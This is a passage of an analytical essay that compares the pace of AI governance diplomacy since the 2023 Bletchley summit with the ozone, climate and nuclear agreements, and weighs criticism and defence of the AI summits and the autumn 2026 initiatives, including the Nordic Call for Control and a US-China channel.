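| Subject | Starting point | First worldwide agreement | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone layer | May 1985: scientists report the ozone hole | September 1987: Montreal Protocol | 2 years 4 months |
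| Climate | November 1988: first meeting of the IPCC | May 1992: UN climate convention | 3 years 6 months |
| Nuclear weapons | June 1946: Baruch Plan | July 1968: Non-Proliferation Treaty opens for signature | 22 years |
| Frontier AI | November 2023: Bletchley Park summit | None by early December 2026 | 3 years 1 month so far |

By this measure AI diplomacy is already slower than the ozone talks and about level with the climate talks. But the starting points are partly a matter of choice. If the count starts in 1974, when chemists warned about the ozone layer, the Montreal Protocol took 13 years. The agreements also differ in how much they require. The climate convention set no binding limits on emissions, and the first treaty that did, the Kyoto Protocol, did not take effect until 2005.

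Several things helped governments reach the ozone agreement quickly. They had adopted a framework convention two months before scientists reported the hole, so negotiators had something to build on. A few companies made most of the ozone-depleting chemicals. The largest, the American firm DuPont, publicly backed international limits in 1986, when it could see a market for substitutes. The American government also wanted controls. The protocol restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that didn't join, and gave developing countries an extra ten years to comply.

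The first version was also modest. It required rich countries to halve their use of the main chemicals by the end of the 1990s, but it let the parties tighten the limits without a new treaty, and they did so within three years.

AI has some of the advantages that helped the ozone agreement. A few companies build the frontier models, and large markets could refuse to buy from sellers outside an agreement. But AI lacks the two advantages that probably mattered most, because nobody has a safer substitute that would earn the leading companies as much, and the American government opposes international controls. AI negotiators could most easily copy the ozone agreement's approach of starting with a modest text that its parties can tighten.

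### The case against the summits, and the case for them

Some critics think declarations have replaced action. Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* (2026) accepts that the New Delhi text had wider support than its predecessors, but calls its commitments minimal. The African think tank also regrets that middle powers, which had formed a coalition in Paris, did not form a new one in New Delhi. Before the Paris summit, its organiser Anne Bouverot called for a world AI organisation that would set binding standards, but the summit did not produce one.

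Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026), published during the New Delhi summit, gives the harshest verdict on the format. It argues that the event was too crowded and had too many agendas to make progress on international rules. It recommends that experts and regional groups work out solutions in smaller meetings, then bring them to the big ones. Poirier's finding about small negotiations supports this recommendation. Chatham House also warns that a crisis may come before any agreement, so people who want better rules should prepare plans for it.

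Host governments also change what the summits focus on. CEPA, a Washington think tank, describes a gradual shift from treating AI as a hazard at Bletchley Park to treating it as an economic asset in New Delhi. The G7 has moved in the same direction. By Kirton's count, 21 of the 24 AI commitments at the 2018 summit in Charlevoix dealt with risks, compared with eight of 47 at Kananaskis. Canada hosted both, so a change of host can't be the whole explanation, and governments in general had become more interested in growth.

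The third complaint is that powerful countries opt out. Aneja and Gupta regret that the United States was absent from the first Global Dialogue, since US policies influence what many other governments do. Aneja and Gupta also see some value in a meeting that the United States doesn't dominate.

Defenders value the summits for what they led to. Velasco and colleagues argue that regular summits turned early discussions into firm commitments and strengthened the position of safety teams inside AI companies. The second claim is plausible, because employees can point to a public promise and a deadline, but confirming it would take interviews. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) notes that the summits were never set up to produce binding standards, and treats them as catalysts for later work. Its main criticism of the New Delhi summit is that the declaration left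 out the UN's new bodies, which were supposed to continue that work.

### The test of autumn 2026

Three years of summit declarations did not lead presidents and prime ministers to renew their diplomacy in autumn 2026. When Norway and Finland launched their Call for Control, its supporters pointed to recent incidents and to warnings by scientists and executives, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. Earlier that month, a former Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had said that AI could kill humanity by the end of the decade, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for slower development.

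However, the best evidence for the defenders is that the bodies created in those years were ready when attention returned. The UN Scientific Panel published its brief on loss of control on the day Norway and Finland launched their text. In November, Burnham based his case for a G20 agreement on a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute told him that AI which improves itself without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months", The Straits Times reports. Burnham also spoke to the heads of AI companies, but they have a commercial interest in the matter. If he had needed to build a testing institute first, he would have waited a year or more for independent advice.

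The evidence is weaker for the claim that summits create shared terms. The Nordic text refers to capability thresholds, an idea close to the one ministers adopted in Seoul, but governments still haven't set any. They also lack a common definition of an incident, which matters for the new channel between Washington and Beijing. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) compares that channel with the Cold War hotline of 1963, which worked because both sides knew what a nuclear incident looked like. The investor Stephen Wu asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would count as an incident, in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. When Bessent set out his plans for the November talks, he did not say whether the channel was working, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026).

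There is also little sign that contacts made at the summits led to that channel. The Tribune traces it to about eight hours of talks in New York between Bessent and China's vice-premier He Lifeng, who also handle trade. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, thinks Trump felt free to discuss AI because he was confident that the United States was ahead. The United States and China, which had stayed out of the Nordic text, made their own arrangement, much as the critics would have predicted.

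The critics' complaint about declarations also still applies. The Nordic text, the Paris Call and the Bridgetown appeal are all voluntary, and none sets a deadline for companies to act. The White House accord sets one, but the American government negotiated it domestically.
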